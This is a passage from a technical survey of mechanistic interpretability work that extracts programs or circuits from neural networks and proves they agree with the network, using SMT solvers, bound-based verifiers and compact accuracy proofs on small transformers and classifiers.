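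*Weights to Code*, by Zhang, Bi and colleagues, gives up exact conversion in return for much shorter programs. In their Discrete Transformer, every variable is a single number. Each head can only copy a number from another position, and each small MLP takes only two numbers as input. During extraction, a statistical test checks whether each head always looks a fixed distance back, or always picks the largest or smallest value in a recent window. For each MLP, symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits its recorded inputs and outputs.

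Take the parity of the last two bits, $x_t$ and $x_{t-1}$. The extracted code contains coefficients such as 3.57 and −0.41, and multiplying it out gives roughly

$$0.99\,x_t + 0.99\,x_{t-1} - 2.00\,x_t x_{t-1} + 0.01.$$

Rounding the coefficients gives $x_t + x_{t-1} - 2x_t x_{t-1}$, which equals 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. The rounded formula solves the task exactly but only approximates what the network computes.

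On 24 tasks with whole-number answers, nearly all from the MIPS benchmark, the extracted programs reached an accuracy of 1.00 on 20, compared with 21 for MIPS itself. They scored 0.99 on the binary adder, which MIPS solved. They failed badly on two tasks, scoring 0.67 on one involving division by three and 0.02 on a simulation of motion in a magnetic field. The method's advantage over MIPS is on tasks with continuous quantities. It handled all five of these, including a damped oscillator, with root-mean-square errors below 0.01. The evaluation excluded benchmark tasks whose rules the method's formula search could not express, such as recognizing palindromes.

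The restrictions also let researchers influence which algorithm the network learns. A network trained to output the larger of two neighbouring numbers normally computes it with an MLP. With the MLPs removed, it learned an attention head that copies the larger number instead. But the restrictions also limit what the network can do. Zhang and colleagues note that tasks which combine information from many positions may need more layers as the input gets longer. No transformer design that can be converted into a program has been shown to match an ordinary transformer on the tasks that make language models valuable.

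### Programs for single attention heads

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) started from ordinary language models and wrote programs only for individual attention heads. The heads came from GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B, Llama-3B and BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. Each program takes a sentence and predicts how strongly the head attends from each token to every other. It does not describe what information the head moves or what the MLPs do with it.

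A language model wrote the programs. For each head, the researchers recorded its attention on simple children's stories and put a summary of the strongest links into a prompt. The model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, replied with a Python function, which it could revise once after seeing its best and worst predictions. The score is the overlap between the real attention matrix $A$ and the predicted one $\hat{A}$:

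$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

It is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 if the two never coincide. The final library has 1,664 programs, one for each head, and cost about $150 to produce.

For 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama, the best program was one written for a different head. Hayes and colleagues take this as a sign that some programs are general enough to describe many heads. It also means that the program written from a head's own data usually did not describe that head well. In TinyLlama, those programs had an average overlap of only 28%. With the best program from the whole library, the paper's main text gives average overlaps of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, but a table in its appendix gives 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. The programs fitted BERT worst. Many of the high-scoring programs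 are simple, and a large share of the heads in GPT-2 mostly attend to the first token.

To test whether the programs capture what matters, the researchers replaced the real attention patterns in the running models with the programs, starting with the best matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average across the three models other than BERT. Programs from the wrong category raised it by more than 1,000% before a tenth of the heads had been replaced. On six question-answering tests, accuracy did not fall significantly until 30–40% of heads had been replaced. The researchers conclude that their method can almost completely capture what those heads do.

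Their own control experiment weakens that conclusion. Deleting the same heads gave nearly the same test scores as replacing them with programs, until about half the heads were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. If a model can do without a head, any harmless replacement will preserve its scores. The programs clearly outperform deletion only for heads replaced later, and in perplexity for GPT-2 and Llama-3B at every level tested. Even there, the evidence is average performance on sampled text, and a 16% rise in perplexity means the altered model differs measurably from the original. Somani's solver proofs support a stronger claim, agreement on every prompt in a declared domain, but they cover much smaller pieces of behaviour.

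## Proving that program and network agree on a declared domain

If the declared domain is small, we can prove that the program P and the network N agree on it by running both on every input. For larger domains, an SMT solver can sometimes prove that they agree without running every input.

### Asking a solver for a disagreement

Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, describe the method for two networks. It works the same way for a network and a program:

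1. Write N as constraints that link its input $x$ to its output $y$.
2. Write P as constraints that link the same $x$ to its output $y'$.
3. Add the limits of the declared domain and the assertion that $y$ and $y'$ differ.
4. Ask the solver whether all these constraints can hold at once.

If the constraints can all be satisfied, the solver returns an $x$ on which the program P and the network N disagree. If it returns "unsatisfiable", no such $x$ exists in the domain, so P equals N there. This conclusion assumes that the constraints describe P and N correctly and that the solver has no bugs.

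The parity network with $c = 1.995$ gives a small example. Take the domain of two-digit strings. After the first digit the state is $x_1$. After the second it is $h = x_1 + x_2 - 1.995r$, where $r = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. The program answers 1 exactly when the two digits differ. The solver receives four constraints:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&x_1, x_2 \in \{0, 1\}\\
&(x_1 + x_2 - 1 \ge 0 \text{ and } r = x_1 + x_2 - 1) \text{ or } (x_1 + x_2 - 1 < 0 \text{ and } r = 0)\\
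&h = x_1 + x_2 - 1.995r\\
&(h > 0.5 \text{ and } x_1 = x_2) \text{ or } (h \le 0.5 \text{ and } x_1 \ne x_2)
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line encodes the relu function as a choice between two cases, and the last line states that the network's answer differs from the program's. The value of $h$ is 0 if both digits are 0, 1 if they differ, and 0.005 if both are 1. The last line is false in every case, so the constraints are unsatisfiable and the answers always match. If the last line instead required $h$ itself to differ from the program's output of 0 or 1, the solver would return the string 11 as a counterexample.

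Proofs of this kind quickly become slow as networks grow. Eleftheriadis and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to detect three ones in a row in a ten-digit binary string, and gave the solver Z3 ten minutes per question. Z3 took 182 seconds to prove that two networks with 457 and 437 parameters always give the same answer. Running both networks on all 1,024 strings would have been far quicker. Z3 ran out of time on the two largest pairs.

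They also compared a digit classifier of 7,960 parameters with a slightly altered copy. Z3 proved within 30 seconds that the two networks' outputs agreed within a loose tolerance when one weight had been changed, but it gave no answer in ten minutes when two had been changed. Finding a counterexample usually took much less time than proving that none existed.

### Why transformers are hard to encode

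Those networks consist of weighted sums and ReLU functions, so they are linear once the solver has fixed which ReLUs are active. A transformer also has three parts that remain nonlinear even then.

*Softmax* is the function that turns an attention head's scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$ into proportions:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_K}}$$

Most SMT solvers cannot handle exponentials, as Eleftheriadis and colleagues point out. The division in softmax also makes each position's attention weight depend on the scores of all the others.

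An attention head computes each score by multiplying a vector from one position (the query) with a vector from another (the key). Both vectors depend on the input, so the score is a product of unknowns and isn't linear, unlike the product of an unknown and a fixed weight. The head then multiplies the proportions it computes from these scores by the contents of the positions, which adds another product of unknowns.

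*Layer normalization* divides by a standard deviation, so it needs squares, a square root and division by an unknown.

Many verifiers replace these operations with linear bounds. For a product $xy$, with $x$ between $l_x$ and $u_x$ and $y$ between $l_y$ and $u_y$, *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) gives the bounds

$$l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y \;\le\; xy \;\le\; u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y.$$

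If $x$ and $y$ both lie between 0 and 1, the bounds only restrict $xy$ to between 0 and $x$. At $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, the true product is 0, but the bounds allow anything up to 1. A verifier that uses such bounds never proves a false claim, but may fail to prove a true one because it can't exclude values that never occur.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) tightens these bounds for a verifier that knows a range for each score and needs the smallest possible value of the weighted sum $c_1a_1 + \dots + c_Ka_K$. It proves that the minimum occurs when the positions with the smallest $c_j$ have their highest scores and the rest have their lowest. After sorting the positions by $c_j$, the verifier has to try only $K + 1$ places to divide them, instead of $2^K$ combinations of highest and lowest scores.

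They tested this on small attention models that classify handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.03. The share of correctly classified images with a proved label rose from 20.3% to 77.8% for a model that tells 0 from 1, and from 0.1% to 1.2% for a model of all ten digits. Rezazadeh and Davoodi note that exact methods such as SMT still don't scale to ordinary softmax attention.

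### Direct proofs for a small transformer

Somani instead changes the transformer, replacing awkward operations with piecewise linear ones. Sparsemax replaces softmax. It subtracts a common threshold from all the scores and sets negative results to zero, with the threshold chosen so that the results add up to one. For scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, the threshold is 1.25, which gives proportions of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Softmax would give 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. In the MLP layers, a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant, replaces GPT-2's smooth activation function. The model still multiplies queries by keys, which is not a piecewise linear operation.

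The proofs concern circuits. Somani obtains a circuit by keeping some of a model's connections and setting the contributions of all the others to zero, then tries to prove four properties on a finite domain:

- *Equivalence:* the circuit makes the same choice between a few candidate tokens as a reference program.
- *Necessity:* deleting any one connection changes the choice on at least one input.
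- *Invariance:* changing parts of the prompt that are irrelevant to the task leaves the choice the same.
- *Robustness:* small changes to the circuit's last internal vector leave the choice the same.

The first model has about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. It learned to close quotations with the matching mark (single or double) and brackets with the matching type (square or curly). Each task has 128 possible inputs. Each task's reference program gives the right answer, so it also serves as the specification, and a circuit equivalent to it is correct. The quotation circuit has three connections and the bracket circuit has six. Somani encoded both directly and verified all four properties for each.

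Trying all 128 inputs would also establish equivalence, so Somani treats the equivalence result mainly as a check on the extraction and the encoding. Robustness was harder to prove reliably. The model used BandNorm, a piecewise-linear replacement for layer normalization, and the verifier could complete its proof only if a small change never moved BandNorm from one linear piece to another. When Somani retrained the model, this condition failed on 64 of the 128 inputs in each task, even for changes a tenth as large. The verifier returned "unknown", although Somani found no change that flipped a decision.

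A model with no normalization avoids the problem, and Somani verified its robustness at every size tested. Encoding it took about 66,000 constraints per connection, compared with 113,000 for the same circuit with BandNorm.

### Proof through a surrogate

Some circuits are still too hard to encode. Somani's second method leaves such a circuit unchanged and fits a small ReLU network, the surrogate, to a table of the circuit's outputs. A solver then compares a proposed program with the surrogate. If the program equals the surrogate and the surrogate equals the circuit on the whole domain, then the program equals the circuit on that domain. The solver proves only that the program equals the surrogate, so showing that the surrogate equals the circuit requires a separate check on every input.

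Somani tried this on circuits derived from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers with most weights fixed at zero, so each neuron has only a few connections, and then pruned each model to the part needed for one task. Somani searched a small language of counters, toggles and simple state machines for programs that matched a quotation circuit and a bracket circuit. Both programs agreed with their circuits on every example used in the search.

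The solver refuted the quotation program with the three-symbol string `!"!`. The circuit and the surrogate close it with a single quotation mark, while the program uses a double one. Since the only quotation mark in the string is double, the program seems to be right and the circuit wrong, as with the rounded parity program and its network. The counterexample rules out the template Somani searched, though a program of another form might still match.

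The bracket program passed. The solver proved that it equals the surrogate throughout the bounded domain, which describes inputs in simplified form.

A proof about a circuit also does not show that the full model works the way the circuit does. The LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* presents evidence that pruning can produce circuits that were not really in the original model. It cites earlier work in which similar methods performed well on vision tasks even when the network's weights were random.

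### Finding a circuit at GPT-2 scale

Somani next trained models the size of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The changes made them slightly worse at predicting text:

| Model | Loss on OpenWebText | Increase over ordinary design |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary design | 3.1340 | |
| Sparsemax | 3.1973 | 0.0633 |
| Sparsemax and leaky relu | 3.1969 | 0.0629 |
| Same, with normalization removed | 3.2056 | 0.0716 |
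| BandNorm only | 3.3180 | 0.1840 |

Somani removed normalization by replacing the standard deviation in each of the 25 layer normalizations with a fixed number, one after another, while training continued for 5,000 steps. This made each normalization linear, so it could be merged into the next layer. The weights could adapt to the change, unlike in the decompiling work of Huang and colleagues, and the loss rose by only 0.0087.

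Somani then looked for circuits by pruning, and tested each one on fresh prompts not used to choose it. A bracket circuit chosen on 256 prompts was right on all of them but on only 247 of 256 fresh ones. One chosen on 512 prompts was right on 255 of 256 fresh ones. One chosen on 768 prompts was right on all 512 fresh ones, but it had 340 connections and used all 144 attention heads, so pruning had hardly localized the behaviour.

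Quotation circuits did better, with no mistakes on fresh prompts in the first two rounds. In the third, a circuit with 17 connections missed one prompt in 512. Both tasks require the model to find an opening symbol and copy its type, so the difference must come from how the model spreads the work across its parts.

### Installing a program in the model

After these failures, Somani stopped looking for an exact circuit and built one, concluding that at this scale "we must build the object we can verify". The domain is the 1,280 quotation prompts from the last round, half for each kind of mark. Pruning had selected a quotation circuit with two attention heads, one in layer 7 and one in layer 9. Somani replaced the part of each head that selects positions to attend to with a short program that applies a fixed rule about tokens and positions. Learned linear maps still determine what the head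 copies. The program heads compute no query-key products, and the positions they select are fixed for any given prompt.

Installing the programs left some errors, so Somani retrained the whole model to correct them. Two attempts of 10,000 steps failed to get every prompt right. A longer effort succeeded, but deleting both program heads from the resulting model changed none of its decisions. The model had a bypass, a route to the answer that didn't use the programs, so a proof about the programs would have described something the model did not need.

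Most of this bypass existed before retraining. Before any program was inserted, deleting the two heads left 1,256 of the model's 1,280 decisions (98.1%) correct, because backup parts already covered those prompts. Retraining only had to extend the backup to the other 24. The backup did rely on other parts of the circuit, since deleting the whole circuit left only 710 decisions correct, not far above the 640 that always giving the same answer would get right.

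Somani therefore froze every parameter outside the program heads and trained only the heads' own linear maps. With the heads deleted, the model is the same before and after training, so training cannot have built a new bypass. The old bypass remains, and the model still gets 1,256 decisions correct without the heads.

Adjusting two numbers, which scale the outputs of the two heads, was enough to make all 1,280 decisions correct. Somani kept a version that trains more of each head because it predicted ordinary text slightly better. Its perplexity is 25.57, compared with 24.67 before the programs went in and about 22.97 for the ordinary design. Making the circuit verifiable therefore raised perplexity by about 11% over the ordinary design.

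A final round of pruning showed that the layer 9 head was unnecessary. The remaining circuit has three connections, which run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the program head in layer 7, and from that head to the output scores. Somani verified all four properties on the 1,280 prompts. Deleting any one of the connections changes the decision on 640 of those prompts.

The proof took 67 seconds in total. An earlier encoding, which treated every intermediate value as an unknown, took about 494 seconds to build for a single prompt and would have taken about a week for all of them. The faster method fixes the prompt first, which also fixes the positions the program selects. It then uses exact fractions to compute which side of zero each leaky relu is on. This reduces the whole circuit to exact scores for the two quotation marks, so the solver does not need to search.

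### The certified radius

Robustness involves infinitely many cases even for one prompt, but without normalization a short formula covers them all. Let $r$ be the circuit's last internal vector. The output layer gives token $t$ the score $u_t \cdot r + b_t$, where $u_t$ is a fixed vector and $b_t$ a fixed number. Suppose token $y$ has the highest score, and let $m$ be its score minus token $t$'s.

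Adding a vector $\eta$ to $r$ changes the lead by $(u_y - u_t) \cdot \eta$. If no entry of $\eta$ is larger than $\varepsilon$ in either direction, the worst choice makes every entry exactly that large and pushes each one the harmful way. The lead then shrinks by $\varepsilon \|u_y - u_t\|_1$, where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the sizes of a vector's entries. So $y$ keeps winning against $t$ for every $\varepsilon$ below

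$$\rho = \frac{m}{\|u_y - u_t\|_1}.$$

This is the certified radius. With more than two candidates, it is the smallest such value over all the rivals.

Suppose $r = (0.5, 0.2)$, the output vectors are $(2, 1)$ for the double mark and $(1, -1)$ for the single mark, and both fixed numbers are zero. The scores are 1.2 and 0.3, so the double mark leads by 0.9. The output vectors differ by $(1, 2)$, whose entries add up to 3, so the radius is $0.9 / 3 = 0.3$. Subtracting 0.3 from both entries of $r$ gives $(0.2, -0.1)$, and both marks then score 0.3. If each entry changes by less than 0.3, the double mark stays ahead.

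Across the 1,280 prompts, the radius ranges from 0.0151 to 0.0364, so changing each entry by up to 0.01 leaves every decision the same. For scale, the standard deviations that Somani froze when removing normalization reach about 0.3 near the output. The radius applies to changes in numbers inside the circuit. Rewording a prompt could change the vector by much more, so the radius provides no guarantee about prompts outside the list.

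### What the proof covers, and what the solver adds

The theorem shows that the three-connection circuit, a modified version of the model, makes the same choice between two quotation-mark tokens as the reference program on all 1,280 prompts. Somani ran the full model on these prompts, and it also picked the right mark every time.

The theorem does not show that the original attention heads followed the installed rules, or that the original model contained a circuit with three connections. It compares only the two marks, so the model might still rank continuing the quotation above closing it. The theorem also does not extend to other prompts. Somani reports that the solver found a counterexample on an artificial input outside the list. There is no comparable result for brackets at this scale.

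Somani argues that a solver is useful even though a computer can run 1,280 prompts in moments, because verification also provides proofs of necessity and invariance, the robustness radius, explicit counterexamples and a traceable chain from the weights to exact arithmetic. But on a finite list, careful enumeration with exact fractions could also establish necessity and invariance. Only the radius covers infinitely many cases, and it comes from a formula. In the GPT-2-scale result, most of the benefit comes from building a circuit simple enough for exact arithmetic.

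A solver is more useful when the domain is too large to list. Jiang and colleagues use one to compare two C-RASP programs on strings of every length. They translate both into Lustre, a language for embedded systems in which each variable updates once per input symbol. For example, the number of opening brackets so far is the previous number, plus one if the current symbol is an opening bracket. The model checker Kind 2, which relies on SMT solvers, then searches for a string on which the programs give different answers.

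Jiang and colleagues used this to search for smaller versions of existing programs, feeding each counterexample back into the search. They found a replacement and proved it equivalent for 15 of 18 test languages within their five-minute limit. The checks took 10 to 91 seconds in total per language. These proofs compare one program with another. Comparing a program with a trained transformer this way would first require translating the transformer exactly into C-RASP, and Jiang and colleagues note that current translations work only for a class of idealized transformers.

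### Circuits proved over continuous regions

Image classifiers provide another kind of domain that nobody can list, because pixel values can vary continuously. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, extract circuits that provably agree with their network throughout such a region. They start from a few images and include every image in which no pixel differs from one of these by more than $\varepsilon$. For each image $z$ in the region, the circuit C and the network N must satisfy

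$$|C(z)_k - N(z)_k| \le \delta,$$

where $k$ is the correct class, the subscript picks out its score, and $\delta$ is the tolerance.

Existing verifiers accept one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues combine the network and the circuit into a single network that feeds both the same input and has two sets of outputs. The verifier α,β-CROWN then tries to prove that the two scores never differ by more than $\delta$. Eleftheriadis and colleagues use Z3 for the same problem, whereas α,β-CROWN uses bounds and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose.

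To find a circuit, they start with the whole network and try deleting its components one by one, from the last layers to the first. A deleted component outputs zero from then on. They keep a deletion only if the verifier proves that the circuit still agrees with the network over the whole region. For comparison, they also run the same procedure with a test on the starting images instead of the proof.

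They used four small networks from research on verification. One reads handwritten digits (MNIST), one classifies colour photographs (CIFAR-10), one recognizes German traffic signs (GTSRB), and one estimates control values for a taxiing aircraft from images of a runway (TaxiNet). The digit network has 10,479 parameters and 34 neurons, in layers of 13, 11 and 10, although the paper gives the total as 31 in places. In the other three, a component is a convolutional filter, a small pattern detector that the network applies across the whole image. The table gives average circuit sizes and times:

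| Network | Components | Size when tested | Tested circuits that hold over the region | Size when proved | Time to find proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

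Testing produced each circuit in less than a second, but most of these circuits failed somewhere in the region. The proved circuits all hold throughout the region and need only one to three more components on average.

The guarantee is fairly loose. In the digit network, pixels may change by 0.01 and the correct class's score may differ by up to 2, so the circuit and the network may still predict different digits. Hadad and colleagues also tried stricter requirements. When no class's score could differ by more than 4, the average circuit kept 28.1 of the 34 neurons. With the original score limit but pixel changes of up to 0.05, it kept 28.8 and took 28 minutes to find. As in Somani's bracket task, requiring more agreement meant keeping most of the network.

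These regions are also small neighbourhoods of chosen images. *Revisiting Differential Verification* proposes a different property for pairs of networks, such as a network and its pruned copy. This property is defined using the network's confidence and can give guarantees over large parts of the input space.

Setting deleted components to zero is somewhat arbitrary, since a neuron may never output zero in normal use. Hadad and colleagues therefore also prove agreement when the deleted components take any values they could jointly have on inputs from a region. Circuits found by setting components to zero passed this stricter test only 38% to 58% of the time. For the photograph network, the circuits that provably pass this test kept 65.6 of the 72 filters on average and took 90 minutes to find.

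Deleting components one at a time can also leave unnecessary parts behind. If a network computes $\mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(x) + x$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, deleting any single term changes the result, so the procedure keeps all three, although deleting both relu terms would change nothing. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the circuit must tolerate both changes to the input and changes to the deleted components, under some conditions on the regions that contain those changes.

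A circuit with all these guarantees is still a smaller network made from the original weights, not a program, and nobody has stated what its neurons represent or what rule they follow. Each circuit in the main experiments also covers only inputs close to three images from one class, so the digit network yielded 100 circuits rather than a single procedure for reading digits. The side-by-side encoding could also compare a program with the network if the verifier supports the program's operations, but someone would first have to write that program.

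## Proving error bounds when the program is only approximate

Most extracted programs differ from their network on some inputs. The programs decompiled from transformers could disagree with their networks on up to one string in ten, so nobody can prove them equal. It may still be possible to prove a weaker theorem, such as that the network N gives the correct answer on at least 95% of the declared domain, or that N's scores never differ from those of a simpler program P by more than some fixed amount.

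A bound on the distance between P and N can also give a bound on N's accuracy. For example, if every score from N is within 0.5 of P's, and the correct answer leads by more than 1 in P on 90% of inputs, N must be right on those inputs and may be right or wrong on the other 10%. Because the conclusion is about N, this kind of proof is useful to engineers who want to keep running the network.

### A transformer that finds the largest number

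*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) proved accuracy bounds for small transformers that find the largest of K numbers. In the main experiments, K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one attention head and no MLP or layer normalization. The researchers trained 151 transformers from different random seeds, which on average got 99.92% of all possible lists right.

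We know that figure exactly because the researchers ran the networks on all $64^4$ lists (about 16.8 million), which takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations (140 trillion) per network. This brute-force proof gives the tightest possible bound and requires no understanding of the network. It was feasible only up to $K = 4$.

To find a shorter proof, the researchers first worked out how the networks do the task. The head attends much more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 adds about 1.24 to its attention score, which multiplies its share of attention by about 3.4. For the list 40, 41, 38, 35, the shares are roughly:

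| Number | 40 | 41 | 38 | 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attention | 22% | 76% | 2% | 0.05% |

The hardest lists for this method contain the largest number once and the number just below it three times. With one 41 and three 40s, the 41 still gets 53% of the attention. A head that followed the rule exactly and copied every number equally strongly would therefore always be right. The trained networks only approximate the rule. For example, they copy numbers below about 7 less reliably, and the order of the list has a slight effect.

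Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any network with this design. The second is the result of running that calculation on a particular network's weights, which gives a lower bound on its accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of operations in the calculation.

The most successful shortcut comes from the way attention adds things up. Fix the largest number in the list, the last number (the network reads its answer from the last position) and one wrong answer. Let $s_i$ be the attention score of the number at position $i$. Let $v_i$ be how strongly that number favours the wrong answer over the right one, including the last number's direct effect on the output. The network prefers the right answer exactly when

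$$\sum_i e^{s_i} v_i < 0.$$

Softmax would also divide by the sum of the $e^{s_i}$, but that sum is positive, so dividing by it doesn't change the sign. If the largest number isn't last, two of the four positions are still free. Say the two fixed positions contribute $A$ to the sum, and a number $t$ in a free position contributes $c(t)$. For any two numbers $t$ and $u$ in the free positions,

$$A + c(t) + c(u) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(A + 2c(t)\bigr) + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(A + 2c(u)\bigr).$$

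If both brackets are negative, the total is negative. So if a network is right when the free positions hold two copies of $t$ and when they hold two copies of $u$, it is also right when they hold one of each. This version ignores the order of the list, but the full proof accounts for it by assuming the least favourable order.

The calculation now needs to consider only three different numbers at a time, so the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of possible values. This cubic proof takes about 34 million operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% on average.

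In even shorter proofs, we can consider only two numbers at a time, which makes it harder to avoid needlessly loose bounds. Suppose we want the smallest value of $f(x,y) + g(y,z)$. Let $f$ be 0 when $y = 0$ and 10 when $y = 1$, and let $g$ be 10 when $y = 0$ and 0 when $y = 1$. The sum is always 10. But if we minimize each function separately and add the results, we get 0, because the two minima use different values of $y$. Moving the average of $g$ for each $y$ into $f$ before taking the minima gives the correct answer, 10. This works well when $g$ hardly varies with $z$, and we can find out which parts of a network hardly vary by studying its mechanism.

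The researchers combined several such tricks in different ways to devise 100 of these shorter strategies, bringing the total to 102 with the cubic and brute-force proofs. The table gives averages over the 151 networks for some of these strategies. The direct path is the part of the last number's effect on the output that bypasses the attention head.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
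| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Shorter, with the averaging trick | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Shorter, without the averaging trick | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Shorter, with a crude bound on the direct path | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003% |

Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds. Among proofs of the same kind, the bounds were tighter for networks that followed the proposed mechanism more closely. This suggests using the bounds to grade explanations, since a better explanation should allow a shorter proof, a tighter bound or both.

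The cubic proof is most impressive on longer lists. The researchers trained further networks for K = 5, 10 and 20. For K = 20 there are about $10^{36}$ possible lists, and brute force would take $2^{70}$ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 94.1% for K = 5, 91.4% for K = 10 and 88.4% for K = 20. Unlike many of the proofs in earlier sections, these cover domains too large for a computer to check every input.

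Sampling is a better way to measure a network's accuracy if that is all one wants to know. It put the K = 20 networks at about 99.5%, and 100,000 random lists are enough to estimate such a figure to within about 0.05 percentage points with 95% confidence. The proof guarantees a minimum accuracy, but that minimum is much lower than the sampled estimate. More than a tenth of the lists have no guarantee, and an adversary could look for failures among them. Like most neural network verifiers, the proofs treat the weights as exact real numbers. Gross and colleagues describe what a proof about floating-point arithmetic would need but leave that proof to future work.

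### Structureless noise

The main obstacle to short proofs was the part of the weights that nobody could explain. The table of attention scores has a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the head might attend to. Its rows are almost identical, and the scores rise steadily along each one. Singular value decomposition, which splits a table into simple patterns, shows that this pattern is about 620 times larger than the next one.

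The network computes this table rather than storing it. It multiplies several smaller matrices, each of which also consists of one main pattern plus a small residue. When the researchers multiplied the matrices out, the residues hardly affected the result. But multiplying them out is slow, so for a shorter proof they tried bounding each residue separately. They then had to allow for the worst way the residues could combine. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy bound trivial.

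The worst-case error is much larger than the real error because it assumes that every unexplained term pushes the score in the same direction. Suppose there are 1,000 such terms, and each changes the score by at most 0.01 in either direction. If they all push the same way, the total can reach 10. If their signs are unrelated, the total is typically about $0.01 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 0.3$ or less. If the network's correct answer leads by 2, an error of that size would not change the answer, but a proof based on the worst case would fail. Adding up the actual terms for every input would fix the proof, but a short proof is supposed to avoid that work.

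Such residues are called structureless noise because they follow no pattern that a proof could use. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why these errors don't build up from layer to layer. If they are right, better interpretability tools would not remove this obstacle, because there would often be no such reason to find.

### Modular addition and permutations

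Two follow-ups in 2024 applied the approach to networks with ReLU layers. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied one-layer transformers that add numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 = 11. The networks represent each number as an angle on a circle. Averaging the vectors for $a$ and $b$ gives a vector that depends on half of $a + b$, and the MLP then has to double the vector's angle.

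Earlier researchers had confirmed that the MLP does this by trying every input, without explaining how. Yip and colleagues found that it approximates an integral. Let $k$ be one of the few frequencies that a network uses, and let $c$ be a candidate answer. Then

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{relu}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b) + \varphi\right)\right]\cos(kc + 2\varphi)\, d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\bigl(k(a+b-c)\bigr).$$

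The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. Each neuron handles one value of $\varphi$, and summing the neurons is like estimating the area under a curve with rectangles. The formula serves as P, and the trained MLP approximates it with 512 neurons.

The researchers first measured the approximation error on every input. In the network they studied most closely, the error was between 3% and 5% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. They then derived an error bound that a computer can calculate from the weights without running any inputs. This bound is between 48% and 70%, which is 11 to 16 times the real error. The calculation treats the curve as if it were at its steepest everywhere, and it doesn't account for errors in neighbouring rectangles that cancel out. The bound also covers only the MLP's approximation, not the accuracy of the whole network.

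The task has only 3,481 pairs of inputs, so nobody needs a short proof for it. The researchers wanted to test the explanation, which requires every neuron to use the same main frequency for its input and its output. This was true in 100 of the 151 networks they trained. Where the approximation was good in those 100 networks, the median error bound was 40%, compared with 85% for a bound that doesn't use the explanation.

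The other follow-up settled a disagreement about networks that combine permutations. There are 120 permutations of five objects, each a way of rearranging them. The network receives two of these and must output the single permutation equivalent to applying one after the other. Two earlier papers had proposed different explanations of the algorithm such networks use. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both had missed, and used proofs to compare their explanation with one of the earlier ones.

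Their calculation follows the pattern described at the start of this section. They build an idealized network that implements the proposed algorithm exactly, and find how far the correct answer's score is ahead of any other candidate's. They then bound the distance between the idealized network and the real one, and count the input pairs for which the lead is larger than this bound. The new explanation makes the calculation fast because, in the idealized network, a candidate's score depends only on how the candidate differs from the right answer. The lead is therefore the same for all 14,400 pairs, and the computer needs to check only one.

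For 45 of 100 trained networks, the calculation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force. For about half of the networks, it guaranteed nothing. The researchers examined those failures and found that many of the networks did depart from the proposed algorithm. The earlier explanation they tested, in which each neuron responds to certain subsets of the permutations, gave an accuracy bound of 0% for every network.

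Experiments that altered the networks' internal values had not exposed this weakness. Wu and colleagues repeated those experiments on a network they knew the earlier explanation could not fit, and got qualitatively similar results. A tight bound is therefore strong evidence that an explanation is right, but a bound of 0% is weaker evidence that one is wrong, because whoever constructed the proof may have been too pessimistic.

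### Errors that compound from block to block

All the networks so far have a single layer of attention or neurons. A language model has many blocks in sequence, each usually attention followed by an MLP, and an error in one block passes through all the later ones. To bound its effect, we need to know how much each block can stretch a difference between two inputs. A block has Lipschitz constant $L$ if its outputs for any two inputs are never more than $L$ times as far apart as the inputs.

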